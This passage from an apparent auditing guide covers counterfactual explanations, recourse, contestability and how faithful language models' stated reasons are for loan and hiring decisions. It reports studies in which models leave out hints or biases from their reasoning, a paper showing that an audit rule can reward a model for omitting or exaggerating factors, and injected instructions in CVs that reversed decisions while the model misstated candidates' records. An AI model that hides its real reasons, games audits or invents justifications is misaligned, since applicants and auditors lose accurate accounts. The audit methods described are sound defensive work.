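The auditor has to use the exact figures in the letter, because search software can stop just short of its target. When Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would bring patients' diabetes risk scores to 0.5, the ones they reported gave scores of 0.51. That is close enough for an illustration, but a lender with a strict limit of 0.5 would still refuse the applicant. Rerunning the whole process, including any fraud check, also catches cases where the model would approve the applicant but another rule would not.

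Software can also propose impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. When the search measured closeness by plain squared distance, it proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although the students' real averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. It also proposed a race of 0.3, although the data used only 0 and 1. Adjusting the distance for each feature's spread and restricting race to 0 or 1 fixed both problems.

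### What the person can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that they can act on. Their method solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where a is a set of changes, +1 means approval and A(x) contains only the changes open to this person. It excludes a younger age, for example, and lets someone gain a PhD but not lose one. For a linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted features, the solver either finds the cheapest change or proves that none exists. It took less than 0.1 seconds per person in their experiments.

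The proof is valuable because an ordinary search may miss an answer, so a lender that reports "no recourse found" after such a search has not shown that the applicant has no way to qualify.

Whether recourse exists can depend on the threshold. With the limit at 6 points, the lender declines only people with both high utilisation and a short history, so all of them could qualify by lowering their utilisation. If the limit were 2.5, the lender would also decline someone whose only mark was a missed payment, and that person could only wait for the entry to disappear from their record.

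It is also hard to make a recommended change without affecting other features. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a model uses income and length of employment, and the explanation recommends a higher income. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, their length of employment falls to zero and they may be refused again. If they wait for a raise, both features improve, so they need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests. An applicant who doesn't know that length of employment counts could change jobs and undo their other improvements. The auditor can test for this by combining the recommended change with likely changes in other features. In the loan example, the recommendation to lower utilisation is safe, because the remaining marks can never add up to more than 5.5.

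Partial progress towards a target can also be a problem, as can overshooting it. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone could stay too long. The auditor should therefore test values on the way to the target and beyond it. Very large changes are another warning sign, as in FinRegLab's path-to-approval task.

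To compare groups, Ustun and colleagues propose calculating the smallest feasible change that would reverse the decision for each refused person in a sample. An auditor can then compare the typical size of that change and the share of people with no recourse. Suppose refused applicants in one age group typically use 78% of their card limits, and those in another use 98%. The groups have the same marks, scores and letters, but one has to lower its utilisation by 3 percentage points and the other by 23. Even the same change can be harder for one group than another, since repaying €700 is more difficult on a low income.

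### Advice that stops working

Lenders retrain their models, so a change that would have got an applicant approved in March may not be enough in September. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. Without such an agreement, the auditor can have the lender retrain its model on several random samples of its data and count how often the recommended changes still lead to approval.

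Sometimes advice fails because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours applicants with a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub. Studying for the degree teaches people to program, but anyone can fake GitHub activity with a tool that posts updates every day. If many rejected applicants do this, activity stops predicting skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and people who followed the advice are rejected again.

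König and colleagues distinguish between causes of being qualified, such as a degree, and effects of it, such as GitHub activity. They compared ordinary counterfactuals with two methods that use a causal model of how features influence one another. One searches for the easiest action likely to change the prediction, and the other for the easiest action likely to make the person qualified. In a test based on college admissions data, they retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. The acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% with ordinary counterfactuals and with the method aimed at the prediction, but did not change with the method aimed at qualification.

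König and colleagues designed the experiment to bring out the problem. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the effect was easier to change, so two of the methods always recommended changing it. Real recommendations may be less one-sided. But even advice to change a true cause can fail. In an example they constructed, people who take a degree after being rejected are mostly less able to work independently than earlier graduates. Once these newer graduates make up 20% of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with their profile.

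The declined applicant could run into the same problem. Suppose she owes €8,200 on cards with a total limit of €10,000. She could lower her utilisation to 75% by repaying €700, or to 74.5% by opening another card with a limit of €1,000, which would leave her debt unchanged. The new card would add an inquiry to her record, but she already has enough of those to get the full 2.5 points, so she would score 5.5 and be approved. If many applicants did this, low utilisation would become a weaker sign that someone will repay.

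König and colleagues advise organisations to recommend only changes that can improve a person's real qualification. "Repay €700 of your card debt" is therefore better advice than "lower your utilisation". Testing the model cannot show whether repaying debt really makes default less likely, because that depends on how borrowers behave. The auditor can ask whether the lender has checked how well people who followed its advice later repaid their loans. König and colleagues' restriction applies to advice, not to the reasons given for a refusal.

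### Who chooses the counterfactual

Any of three minimal changes would change the applicant's result, and a lender that sends only one can choose whichever suits it. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender can also choose which outcome to explain. Someone who wants a low-interest loan may be told how to qualify for a high-interest one, perhaps because it is more profitable, and never learn that a lower rate would require different changes.

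A well-meaning lender also has trouble choosing what to advise. To know whether this applicant would rather repay debt now or wait ten months, it would need to know about her savings and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to give advice that respects her choices.

The lender could instead send several counterfactuals or let applicants try out changes online. But each answer reveals a little about the model, and with enough answers someone could reconstruct it. Barocas and colleagues say that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

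In the loan example, an auditor can reasonably expect the letter to list all three changes. That isn't practical when a model has a hundred or more counterfactuals per applicant, as in the German credit data that Bordt and colleagues examined. In that case, the auditor should ask for a written rule for choosing among them and check that the software follows it.

### Contesting the decision

Recourse is for applicants who accept the refusal, and contesting is for those who think it was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König define contesting by comparing the lender's actual decision with two kinds of correct decision:

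| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | Whether the true probability of repayment, given her true features, is above the lender's threshold |
| Actual | Whether the model's estimate, given the features on record, is above that threshold |

She has grounds to contest the refusal if it differs from either correct decision. Both standards come from the lender's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside whether the lender's threshold is fair or its data reflect discrimination, although people can contest decisions on those grounds too.

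They argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can show that a model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case, but not that it made one in her case. In one of their examples, a model trained on German credit data refuses a man who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved him if he had asked for 38 more. If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval.

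For example, suppose the lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model's estimate is twice the true chance for everyone below 50%. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender correctly refuses her. Someone with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The first applicant's counterfactual exposes a real fault in the model, but correcting that fault would not get her a loan.

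LIME provides even weaker evidence. For the man in the German data, it suggested that asking for more money improved his chances. If that conflicts with a sound rule about lending, some of the model's probabilities near his case are wrong, but possibly not by enough to change any decision. Anchors might return the rule that the model refuses nearly everyone with a long loan and a low balance. If an expert knows that some of those people should be approved because of their savings, the model is wrong about some of them, but perhaps not about the applicant.

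The German example came from a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limit. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A well-tested credit model should produce fewer such absurdities, but the logical point applies to any model.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves choices, such as the random seed, that are unrelated to which applicants deserve a loan. Suppose the lender uses the same process to train 100 models of about equal accuracy, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If she deserves approval, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30% are. A model picked at random therefore has at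 least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

This calculation assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. It also assumes that the models were chosen at random, without regard to her case. Otherwise, someone could keep training models until one approved her. Even if these assumptions hold, a 30% chance of error is a better argument for having a person review the refusal than for reversing it, because most of the models would refuse her. The argument for reversal would be much stronger if most of them would approve her.

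Wrong data are a more direct reason for reversal. If the applicant can prove that an entry is false, and the model approves her once the lender corrects it, the lender can defend the refusal only by disputing its own model. To find out whether a correction would matter, she needs to see her data and try different values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. She should be able to test several corrections together, because correcting both the missed payment and the inquiries would reverse the refusal, even though correcting either one alone would not.

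The remaining kind is evidence that the model ignored. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay, and a loan applicant might show that she missed a payment because her bank failed to carry out a transfer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information never increases the average number of wrong decisions if the predictions are ideal. In practice, the lender has no model that can take into account a bank's letter apologizing for the failed transfer, so a person has to decide how much it matters.

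According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this, including what-if access and information about disagreement between models. The Court of Justice has not gone nearly that far. It remarked that an account of how different data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation, so an auditor can recommend what-if access but should not report its absence as a breach.

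### A true letter that hides an error

Suppose the applicant uses 60% of her card limits, but the record shows 82% because a card company misreported one of her limits. With the right figure, she would have got the loan. The lender's letter cites only her missed payment and recent inquiries, both recorded correctly, so she accepts the refusal.

A counterfactual letter can hide the error just as well. "With no missed payment and fewer inquiries, you would have got the loan" is true of the model and contains no unnecessary change. The same goes for "With a credit history of 24 months, you would have got the loan." Neither gives her a reason to look at her utilisation. "With lower card utilisation, you would have got the loan" might not help either, because she could take it to mean lower than her actual 60%. She would notice the mistake if the letter read, "Our records show that you use 82%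 of your card limits. At 75% or lower, you would have got the loan." A letter that someone might use to contest a decision should therefore give both the recorded value and the required one.

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals help people find errors, because someone with tens of thousands of entries on file can't check them all and needs to know which ones affected the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) reply that errors tend to be random, so the one counterfactual that a lender sends may well concern a feature other than the one with the error. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the applicant's debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. They conclude that it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to ask her to confirm her data.

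That is clearly right for a model with four features. With hundreds of features, most people would struggle to check the whole list, and a set of counterfactuals could show them where to start. An applicant is best off with both the full list and the counterfactuals.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote view counterfactuals more favourably in other cases, partly because they set a lower standard. They require only enough information to start a review, not enough to overturn a decision. By that standard, a counterfactual that reveals a nearby error might be enough if it also gives a serious reason to doubt the decision in question.

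Counterfactual explanations are most clearly useful when they point to discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives a rejected applicant a strong basis for demanding a review, even if a smaller change to something else would also have led to an interview. Wachter and colleagues generated similar explanations from a neural network that predicted law-school grades. Two black students would have had an average predicted grade if they had been white and had better exam results. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignored race, so an auditor has to test protected features separately.

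Testing features one at a time may not be enough. Huang and Grote point out that a model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With two yes-or-no features there are 3 alternatives to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

A counterfactual can also show that a general pattern doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have given him this rating if he ate meat. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he knows this or someone points it out to him. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from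 a case worker who knows the field. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy, but someone may run out of questions before finding the error.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues mainly ask what should oblige a lender to reverse a decision. They leave out discrimination, where Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful. Both papers conclude that an organisation cannot meet its duty to people who contest decisions just by sending them a counterfactual it has chosen.

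An auditor can measure how well a lender's refusal letters reveal errors by planting errors in a test copy of the system. The auditor takes approved applicants, changes one entry for each so that the model refuses them, and checks whether the letter names that entry. For example, an applicant with low utilisation, a short history, a missed payment and many inquiries scores 5.5 and is approved. Changing the recorded utilisation to 82% raises the score to 9.5 and the model refuses the applicant, but the lender's software gives the missed payment and the inquiries as the reasons. It would do the same for every such applicant, so none of their letters would name the false entry.

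## Reasons given by language models

The lender could replace its points table with a language model that reads the whole application file, makes the decision and writes the reasons. Suppose this model declines the applicant and cites her missed payment and recent inquiries. SHAP or a counterfactual search would calculate reasons from the model's responses to changed inputs. The language model instead writes them as it writes any other text, one likely word after another, which does not guarantee that they match what determined the decision. This is also a concern, though a smaller one, when a language model only rewords another model's attributions.

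Many current models, called reasoning models, write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. This reasoning trace can influence the final answer because it comes first, but it may leave out facts that affected the decision. The applicant would normally see only the final answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is not definitive evidence. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate. An auditor therefore has to use the lender's exact prompt and settings and run each test more than once.

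### Changing one fact and reading the reasons

The main test compares what moves the decision with what the reasons mention:

1. Choose a fact and write two versions of the application that differ only in that fact, such as utilisation of 82% and 60%.
2. Run both versions through the lender's system.
3. Repeat this with many applications, and count how often the decision changes in each direction.
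4. Wherever the decision changed, check whether the stated reasons mention the fact.

The auditor needs both directions because a model with a random element will sometimes change its decision for no reason. Suppose the auditor raises utilisation in 500 applications. In 40 of them an approval becomes a refusal, and in 12 a refusal becomes an approval. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, compares the two counts b and c:

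(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 15.1

If utilisation had no effect, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so utilisation almost certainly matters. It lowers the approval rate by 28 in 500, or 5.6 percentage points. An auditor who tests many facts needs a higher limit, because some will seem to matter by chance. For 20 facts, the limit is about 9.1.

This shows that a fact matters in general, but not that it decided one person's case. To check the declined applicant's case, the auditor can run her file 20 times with utilisation at 82% and 20 times with it at 60%. If the model refuses her 19 times at 82% and 3 times at 60%, utilisation mattered to her refusal, and a letter that leaves it out is incomplete.

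Changing one fact at a time can also miss a real reason. In the points table, for example, changing the missed payment alters the decision only if the inquiries are changed too. The auditor should therefore change facts in pairs before calling a stated reason false.

### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this test and applied it to seven language models that decided on loans, job interviews and university admissions. A separate language model read 30 inputs for each task, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might matter. The software then wrote pairs of applications, one with the factor and one without. It reported a factor if the effect on decisions was statistically significant and the deciding model's reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

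Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on one of the 2,500 invented loan applications. The financial details were identical, and neither response gave religion as a reason. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but said that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved it. Either response would have seemed sensible to someone who read only that one. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

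Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions without citing gender. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. The effects on loan decisions ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain factors, either openly or secretly. The software detected 85% of the secret preferences and never reported an open one as unmentioned. The size of the natural effects is less certain, since about a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The altered applications may also differ in more than the intended factor. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, and some faulty ones may have passed. The software can't find a factor that nobody proposed, so an auditor should add candidates from the lender's own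 data and from complaints.

### How often models mention what changed their answer

Researchers first ran this kind of test by planting hints in prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prompt could easily steer a model's answer, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' step-by-step explanations did not mention these influences.

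In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with reasoning models. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor can't assume that a long explanation is complete. These low rates were probably still an improvement on older models, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without a reasoning stage.

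Young then tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
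| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag next to the question contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the model may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader standard. An auditor therefore can't apply a published study's rate to a lender's system, even if the lender uses the same model.

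A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The search was crude, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for reasons. Still, an auditor should ask the lender to keep the traces and should compare them with the letters. If the trace for the declined applicant discusses her utilisation at length and the letter doesn't mention it, the auditor has found the omission without running any test.

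### What counts as a mention

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases found the hint in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining cases raised this to 82.6%. A single stricter judge, which checked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with the strict judge, at 68.3%.

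Most of the disagreement was about hints that the reasoning mentioned but didn't clearly rely on. Similarly, a loan file can say "Card utilisation is 82%, but this is not a concern", which mentions the factor but would be false if lower utilisation would have reversed the refusal. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such a dismissal as a mention, which makes sense for finding factors that the reasoning never mentions. For a refusal letter, the auditor should require a statement that the fact counted against the applicant. Two people should apply this definition to a sample of letters before any software does. If a looser definition would change the result, the auditor should report both figures.

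### Why checking only the stated reasons rewards omissions

Each test requires several runs of the model, so an auditor may decide to test only the reasons that the model gave. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, from October 2026, shows mathematically why this is a mistake if the result of the audit has consequences.

In the paper's setting, a model answers a question and rates the influence of each factor from 0 to 1. An auditor replaces a factor n times and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses points equal to the square of the difference between its rating and that measurement. If p is the rating and Δ is the true probability that a replacement changes the answer, the average loss for a factor that the auditor checks is

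(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term arises because the auditor tries only a few replacements, and it applies even to a perfectly accurate rating. Suppose that replacing the utilisation figure changes the decision half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. An accurate rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average, and a rating of 0 loses 0.333. But if the auditor picks factors in proportion to their ratings, a factor rated 0 is never checked and loses no points, so the model scores best by leaving utilisation out.

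If the auditor picks factors without regard to the ratings, utilisation is equally likely to come up whatever the model reports, and the accurate rating loses a quarter as much as the rating of 0. The paper simulated an agent that always chooses the best-scoring ratings, using influences measured in 4,000 answers from real models:

| How the auditor picks factors | Accurate | Left out | Exaggerated |
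|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for each reported factor checked | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Regardless of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus, which was meant to encourage complete reports, encouraged the agent to claim influence for factors that had none. When the auditor ignored the ratings when choosing which factors to test in 10% of the checks, and followed them in the rest, about 98% of the agent's ratings were accurate, with no change in the total number of checks.

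An independent share of 10% may not always be enough. Under the paper's formula, if four factors each change the decision half the time, rating them all 0 remains worthwhile unless the independent share exceeds 25%. With ten replacements per factor instead of three, this threshold falls to about 9% because the measurements are less noisy. An auditor who expects many borderline cases should use a larger independent share or more replacements.

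The five Qwen and DeepSeek models tested in the paper followed these incentives much less reliably than the simulated agent. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, they almost always switched between leaving factors out and reporting accurately, depending on the audit rule. When the prompt only described the rule, they adapted far less. So there is little evidence that current models omit reasons to avoid checks unless someone spells out the benefit. The risk is greater if a developer trains a model to score well on such checks, or a lender keeps adjusting its prompt until the stated reasons pass.

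The paper also describes a model that may have hidden its use of gender. In the question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well, and the model answered that John was good at maths. The model rated the influence of identity as 0, but changing identity changed its answer. That change may not show bias, because the paper's method for such questions swaps the two people's attributes. If the swap made Helen the one who did well, the new answer was correct. An auditor has to read the altered inputs before treating a changed answer as evidence of bias.

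### An audit of hiring systems

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) tested four language models as CV screeners. The researchers wrote a baseline CV for each of 14 jobs and made 14 variants of each, removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Each model judged each of the 210 CVs 20 times. The study compared six decision formats: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four.

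The effect of missing qualifications was easier to see in scores than in shortlisting decisions. When three required qualifications were missing, the average score fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs with every model. The shortlisting rate fell for 12 jobs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but for only 2 with Nemotron-3-Ultra. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. An auditor who looks only at final decisions could therefore conclude that a qualification has no influence when it does. If the lender's system produces a score, the auditor should record it too.

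The checklists look like detailed reasons, but they were often wrong. The models detected between 26% and 87% of the missing requirements. The order of the CVs also affected the models' choices. All four picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second, and two picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. No applicant would expect to be rejected because of the order of the files, so an auditor has to test for its effect.

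Roy and colleagues also examined what happened to the reasons when someone tried to override a decision without permission, either through a request from a user or through an instruction planted in the CV. They compared 2,191 pairs of responses, with and without such an attempt:

| Result of the attempt | Pairs | New problems in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reversed | 93 | 93 (100%) |
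| Decision unchanged | 2,098 | 8 (0.4%) |

In one of the reversed cases, a requirement went from "not met" to "met" although the CV had not changed. The reasons had changed to suit the decision. The 100% is partly a result of the definition, because a reversal nobody had the right to request has no valid justification. The study is more useful for showing that a model may misstate the candidate's record to justify such a reversal. A company that monitors only decisions would have missed the eight other cases. Roy and colleagues checked whether the reasons agreed with the CV and with the user's permissions, not whether they matched the model's internal computation.

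A lender can check its refusal letters by comparing every factual statement in a sample of them with the applicants' documents. It should also record exceptions separately. If a manager waives a missed payment, the file should contain both the missed payment and the waiver, not a statement that the applicant paid on time.

### Looking inside the network

Changing inputs shows which facts matter but not how the model uses them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to follow the computation itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the network, traced which internal patterns influenced which others, and suppressed some of those patterns to see whether the output changed as expected.

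In one example, researchers traced how a language model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the approximate size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The explanation the model produced when asked was the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the tracing found a different one. Changing the numbers would have done little to reveal the difference, because both methods give the same total.

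This kind of tracing is not yet a practical way to audit individual loan decisions. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people needed a few hours to understand the result even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A loan file can run to many pages. Tracing also requires the network's weights, which a lender that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

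Internal methods are more realistic for following up a specific finding. Arcuschin and colleagues note that earlier research on hiring examined the internals of models and confirmed that their representations of demographic groups caused similar biases. If an auditor finds that religion changes loan decisions, the model's developer could look for an internal representation of religion and test whether suppressing it removes the effect. If it does, an accidental difference between the altered applications is less likely to be responsible. The auditor doesn't need this confirmation to report that the letters left out a factor that changed decisions.

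### What stated reasons are good for

A model's reasons can be incomplete and still contain useful information about how it decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by testing whether the reasons help someone predict the model's other decisions. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. They predicted once with the model's stated reasons and once without. The measure is

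(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is 30% of the possible improvement. The figures for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's reasons helped.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues substituted reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer, the figure for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model's own reasons helped more in all five families, but by no more than about 4 percentage points.

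The reasons led all five predictors to the wrong answer for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it steered into the men. In the income data, though, changing education or occupation was more likely to produce misleading reasons than changing race or sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures came from difficulty describing complicated judgments, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

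They also criticise tests with planted hints, because newer models are less likely to be misled by them, which leaves little to measure. That is a good reason to test with realistic changes to real applications, as a loan audit would. But their own measure is an average, which they acknowledge may not give enough assurance where every case matters. For example, a lender can't defend an inaccurate refusal letter by showing that its letters are informative on average.

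Stated reasons are most useful to an auditor as leads. If a trace contains the sentence "the applicant's name suggests a minority background", the auditor can change the name and check whether the decision changes. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such remarks in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, and in loan cases it typically added that the information was irrelevant, which the same test can check. A trace without such remarks is much weaker evidence, because the other models in the study were often influenced by factors they didn't cite.

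A lender can also make its model's reasons easier to test. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used one call to a language model to classify network traffic and another to explain the result. The second call couldn't change the decision. It had to copy its evidence word for word from the input and could propose one change that would reverse the result. The researchers then reran the classifier with only the quoted evidence, without that evidence, and with the proposed change, and found that the quoted items often affected the decision.

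Quoting gives the auditor exact entries for the removal and keep-only tests, and a proposed change to check by rerunning the model. It doesn't make an explanation true, because the second call generates text about a decision that has already happened.

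## Turning model output into reasons for non-experts

An applicant who is refused credit sees only a short letter, whatever method produced the reasons. One of the credit models that Blattner and colleagues tested used 1,306 features, while US guidance discourages giving more than four reasons. To turn a model's output into a letter, a lender groups related features, decides how many reasons to give, matches them to standard phrases and writes the text. Each step discards information. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022) treats extracting the information, translating it into understandable reasons and presenting it as separate tasks. An auditor should ask the lender to save the result of each step, because it is otherwise hard to tell which step caused a bad letter.

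### Grouping related features

Lenders often group features even when the model is simple. A traditional model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a machine-learning model has separate ones for payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late. A letter listing all three would use most of its space on one problem.

Grouping features can remove the detail that an applicant needs to spot an error. If the reason given is "late mortgage payments", she can't tell whether her record shows one payment that was 30 days late or several that were 90 days late. To measure this loss, the auditor can count the cases in which one feature accounts for most of its group's attribution, say 80%. In those cases the lender could have named that feature instead of the group.

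A group can also hide a reason if some of its features raise the score and others lower it. Suppose high utilisation adds 3 points and a long-held card subtracts 2. The card group then adds only 1 point and may drop out of the letter, although utilisation alone would have ranked above inquiries, which add 2.5. The auditor should list every feature that would have appeared in the letter on its own but was left out with its group.

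Some features combine several facts before they enter the model. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, which used 32,581 loan applications, the second most important feature was the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflected interest rates and past defaults. The separate feature for past defaults ranked sixteenth out of 17. A letter based on these attributions would probably not mention past defaults, even though they affected decisions through the grade. An auditor can detect this by changing a past default in the raw data, recalculating the grade and rerunning the model.

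### Choosing how many reasons to give

The simplest way to measure what a short list of reasons leaves out is to calculate the share of the score gap that the listed reasons cover. The lender's letter to the declined applicant lists the missed payment and the inquiries, whose attributions of 3 and 2.5 cover 5.5 of the 9.5 points, or 58%. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the four largest attributions made up 72.3% of the total on average, and for at least half of the applicants examined, it took six or more features to reach 80%.

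When some features lowered the risk, the auditor should divide by the sum of the attributions that raised it instead of by the gap. With attributions of 6, 3 and −2, that sum is 9, so the first reason covers 67% and the first two cover 100%. Dividing by the gap, which is 7, would give 129% for the first two.

A letter can have high coverage and still be poor. The lender names the two features with the largest attributions, so no other pair could cover more of the gap. Utilisation and history would cover only 42% of it, but they are the two features that could each have reversed the refusal if changed alone. The auditor should therefore report the coverage together with the number of such features that the letter leaves out, which here is two.

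A lender can also fix the coverage and let the number of reasons vary. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) named contributions in order of size until they covered 90% of the total, up to five contributions. For the declined applicant, three reasons reach only 79%, so this rule would put all four in her letter. US guidance would allow this, and Blattner and colleagues note that it even permits a fifth reason when the number of inquiries was a key factor.

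Pan and colleagues also excluded any feature whose average effect was less than a fifth of the strongest feature's. This keeps noise out of the explanations, but in lending it could exclude a rare fact that determined an applicant's result. If a bankruptcy adds 5 points and 1% of applicants have one, its average effect is only 0.05 points, so bankruptcy might never appear in an explanation.

### Matching reasons to standard phrases

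A reason code is a standard phrase that stands for one or more technical features. Lenders can take codes from the official US sample forms or write their own. According to Blattner and colleagues, broad codes are often easier for consumers to understand, but lenders also use them to reduce regulatory uncertainty and to avoid revealing how they assess credit. People decide which features belong to each code, and software usually does the matching. The auditor should ask for the full table of features and codes and check that it covers every feature and any rules outside the model, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy.

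An auditor can measure how much information a broad code loses by calculating how often a reader could guess the real reason from it. Suppose 100 applicants receive the code "card accounts", 50 because of high utilisation, 30 because of high balances and 20 because of low limits. A reader who knew these figures and always guessed utilisation would be right half the time, whereas three separate codes would give the real reason every time.

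Standard reason codes usually name one factor each, so they are poorly suited to explaining decisions that depend on a combination of factors. If a lender gives a declined applicant one code for high card utilisation and another for a short credit history, she might conclude that each counted against her separately. A custom code, such as "high card utilisation combined with a short credit history", would be more accurate.

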